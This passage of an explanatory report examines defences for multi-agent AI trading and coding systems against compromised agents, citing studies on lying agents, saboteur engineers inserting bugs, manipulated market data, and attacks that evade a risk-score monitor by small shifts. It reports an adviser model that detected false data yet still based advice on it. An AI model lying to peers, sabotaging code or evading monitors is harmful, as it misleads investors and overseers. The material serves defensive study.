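Choosing F means assuming that no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, including honest agents that are often wrong. The network also needs enough connections that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. This keeps the filtering from splitting the panel into isolated groups. If all seven members of a panel hear one another, the smaller of any two separate groups has at most three members, and each of them hears at least four outsiders, so the panel can use an F of up to 3.

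Lee and colleagues compared this method with the version of CP-WBFT that uses stated confidence. Most of their groups had four strong agents, two weaker honest ones and one hostile agent, which gave a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The group in the last row had four strong agents and three hostile ones. The table shows how often most of the honest agents ended with the right answer when all the agents could hear one another.

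| Questions | Strong model | Strong agents' accuracy at the start | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47% | 75% |
| Five common-sense tests | Qwen3-4B | 53% | 38% | 56% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 0% | 77% |
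| HMMT-25 (competition maths) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

These results are the clearest evidence that letting agents vouch for themselves can give one lying agent control of a group. They are not evidence against the hidden-state version of CP-WBFT, which Lee and colleagues did not test here.

The case for Self-Anchored Consensus is weaker than the comparison suggests. Its final accuracy was usually close to what a single strong agent achieved at the start. In the last row, all four strong agents began with the right answer to every question, so a majority vote of the seven agents would have scored 100%. Self-Anchored Consensus scored 93% after six rounds of filtering and revision. It also makes n(1 + 2T) calls to a language model for n agents and T rounds, so seven agents and six rounds need 91 calls, compared with seven for a vote.

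Its main assumption is that an agent can recognise a good answer when it reads one. That is plausible in maths, where a reader can follow a solution line by line. An analyst agent that has seen only price charts cannot check a report about hidden debts this way. It may give the report a low score because the report conflicts with the charts, and the filter would then discard the only correct warning. The hostile agent in the tests also did not try to persuade the others, and a well-argued lie might earn a high score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent could discard correct answers and remain wrong. They tested only groups of seven and nine agents.

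### Supervisors and correctors

A designer can have an outsider judge the members instead of having them judge one another. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) added one malicious model to groups of five specialised models and compared two defences. In one, the models themselves identified suspicious members, using a vote when the group worked by debate. In the other, an external supervisor scored each model's first answer and disabled the lowest-scoring models before they could influence the rest.

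Averaged over five tests, the defences restored about 95% of the original performance, and external supervisors did 4.5% better than the models policing themselves. Most of that advantage came from systems that route each question to a single model. In debates, which are closer to a trading panel, the two approaches performed almost equally well. A malicious model that the researchers had steered by altering its internal activity lowered the score on CocoNot, a safety test, from 0.298 to 0.200. Self-policing and a language-model supervisor each raised it to 0.365.

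That final score is higher than the score without any malicious model, so the filters probably removed some poor honest answers too. Removing them helps on a test with known answers, but on a trading panel, a supervisor that disables the lowest-scoring report could silence the analyst who found the fraud. The supervisor should send that report for investigation instead. Recovery was weaker on CocoNot than on the other tests, at about 89% on average and 75% in the worst case.

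The supervisor did not have to be a stronger model than the group's members. Yang and colleagues used two supervisors, one of which was the same 7-billion-parameter model they had used for the members. They assumed that the attacker did not control the supervisor, which was a necessary condition.

A designer can also put the check at the end. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain of agents that write software, in which a compromised engineer inserts subtle bugs. In the basic chain, a reviewer writes a report but nobody acts on it. In the improved one, the reviewer states whether it found problems, and if it did, a final agent called the fixer rewrites the code. The table shows by how many percentage points the attack reduced the share of 164 programming problems that the chain solved.

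| Model running every agent | Damage without a fixer | Damage with a fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 53.7 | 0.6 |

Without a fixer, the smallest models did almost no damage as saboteurs because they were too weak to follow the malicious instructions well. Larger models did far more harm as engineers, but they were equally good at repairing it when they served as reviewers and fixers. Even a good report gave no protection if no agent had to act on it.

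A fixer would have less to check against in trading than in programming, because no statement specifies the right trade the way a programming problem specifies what the code should do. It could still check the parts of a decision that have definite answers, such as whether a cited filing exists, whether the figures match it and whether the order fits the fund's rules. McAllister and colleagues also tested only a fixed attacker in one role, on short tasks. An attacker who knew about the fixer might target it directly, and because the fixer writes the final output, compromising it would be as serious as compromising the manager.

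### When an agent recognises bad data and uses it anyway

Detecting manipulation helps only if it changes the decision. *Sell Me This Stock* (2026) replays 23-turn conversations between investors and an AI financial adviser, once with real market data and once with manipulated data. With manipulated data, eight language models recommended products unsuitable for the investor's stated risk tolerance in 65% to 99% of turns. When they cited a stock's risk score, they repeated the false value 80% of the time. No model flagged a problem with the data in any of the 1,840 turns.

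Telling the model to check its own work failed because the check read the same false data. Another check compared the data with what the model had learned in training. With this check, one leading model flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns, but it still based its advice on the false data, and its recommendations were no more suitable than before.

The 65% to 99% range overstates the effect of the attack. An earlier version of *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), covering seven models, reports that 46% to 78% of turns already contained an unsuitable recommendation with genuine data, partly because the adviser had only ten stocks to choose from. The manipulation did consistently make the violations more severe. The standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed, falling from 0.744 to 0.723 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an operator who watched only that measure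 would have missed the attack. These results concern a single adviser, and a panel's manager might respond differently to a warning.

Software can act on a warning more reliably than a model can. Wu and colleagues tested a simple monitor that compares each reported 1-to-5 risk score with a reference value. It caught every instance of the full attack. But when they shifted the scores by at most one point and left the headlines unchanged, the monitor caught nothing, and the attack still changed the recommendations 61% as much as the full version did. The monitor also missed attacks that used biased headlines but no false numbers.

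A stricter monitor would raise more false alarms. Suppose that one decision in 200 is under attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 5% of honest decisions. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real. If every alarm cancelled a trade, the fund would lose many good trades to stop a few bad ones. This is why Wang and Saxena want developers to report an attack's success rate alongside a fixed false-alarm rate. They also found that the risk depends on what the agent was about to do. A fake panel of indicators succeeded 91% of the time against an agent about to hold, but only 12% against one about to buy. A detector could therefore be stricter on days when the agents are leaning towards HOLD.

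*Sell Me This Stock* concludes that a safe system needs a suitability check that uses a data source the agent cannot influence. A trading panel would need a separate connection to a data provider that the analysts can't write to or choose. Two news sites don't count as two sources if both copied the same press release. It would be much harder for an attacker to falsify the company's filing, the exchange's notice of a trading halt and the market price, because all three come from different places.

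### A risk check that cannot trade

The risk check should be separate from the agent that makes the final decision. Na and colleagues' attack on a risk manager that also made the final decision succeeded more than 95% of the time. It is safer for the portfolio manager to propose an order and for a small program of ordinary code to approve, reduce or reject it. The program cannot create or enlarge an order. It reads the fund's holdings and cash directly from the broker and does not accept written explanations, so a message claiming that a senior officer has suspended the controls has no effect.

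An attacker who compromises this program can still block trades or approve trades it should have stopped. Blocked trades are easy to notice if the software reports every rejection to a person. The broker can guard against wrongly approved trades by enforcing its own, looser limits on the account.

The most dependable limits hold even if every analyst and the manager are hostile. If one decision can move at most 2% of the portfolio, a 10% adverse price change costs at most 0.2% of the portfolio. In Wang and Saxena's backtest, a successful false story led an agent with a $10,000 account to commit about $16,000, some of it borrowed. A 10% adverse price change would have cost $1,600, or 16% of the account. Under a 2% limit, the position would have been $200 and the loss $20. The limit has to apply to the fund's own money, because 2% of buying power, which includes money the fund can borrow, would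 be twice as much in that account.

The fund needs a limit on its total holding in each stock as well as on each decision, because an attacker can repeat the attack. Ten purchases of 2% each build a position of 20%, and a 10% fall in the stock then costs the fund 2%. A daily limit only slows this down. At 2% a day, the position reaches 40% in twenty trading days. If the total holding is capped at 5%, the same fall costs at most 0.5%, however many times the attacker succeeds.

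The fund also needs a limit on its total holdings in any one industry. One false story about an industry could make the panel buy five related stocks at once, and five positions at the 5% limit would put 25% of the portfolio in a single bet. An attacker can also do damage without a large position, by making the fund buy and sell the same shares repeatedly. If each round trip costs 0.2% of the amount traded, fifty round trips of 2% cost the portfolio as much as the 10% price move did. A cap on total trading over a rolling period prevents this. Short positions need a lower limit because their potential loss has no upper bound. If a stock triples, a short position of 2% loses 4% of the portfolio.

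Limits delay the fund's response when the panel is right. If a fund holds 10% of its money in a company and one analyst proves that the company's accounts are false, a limit of 2% of the fund per decision spreads the sale over five decisions, and the price may fall in the meantime. Exempting all sales from the limit would avoid the delay but let a hostile agent sell the fund's best holdings in one order. A designer could allow a larger sale only after the separate checker has confirmed the evidence or a person has approved the sale.
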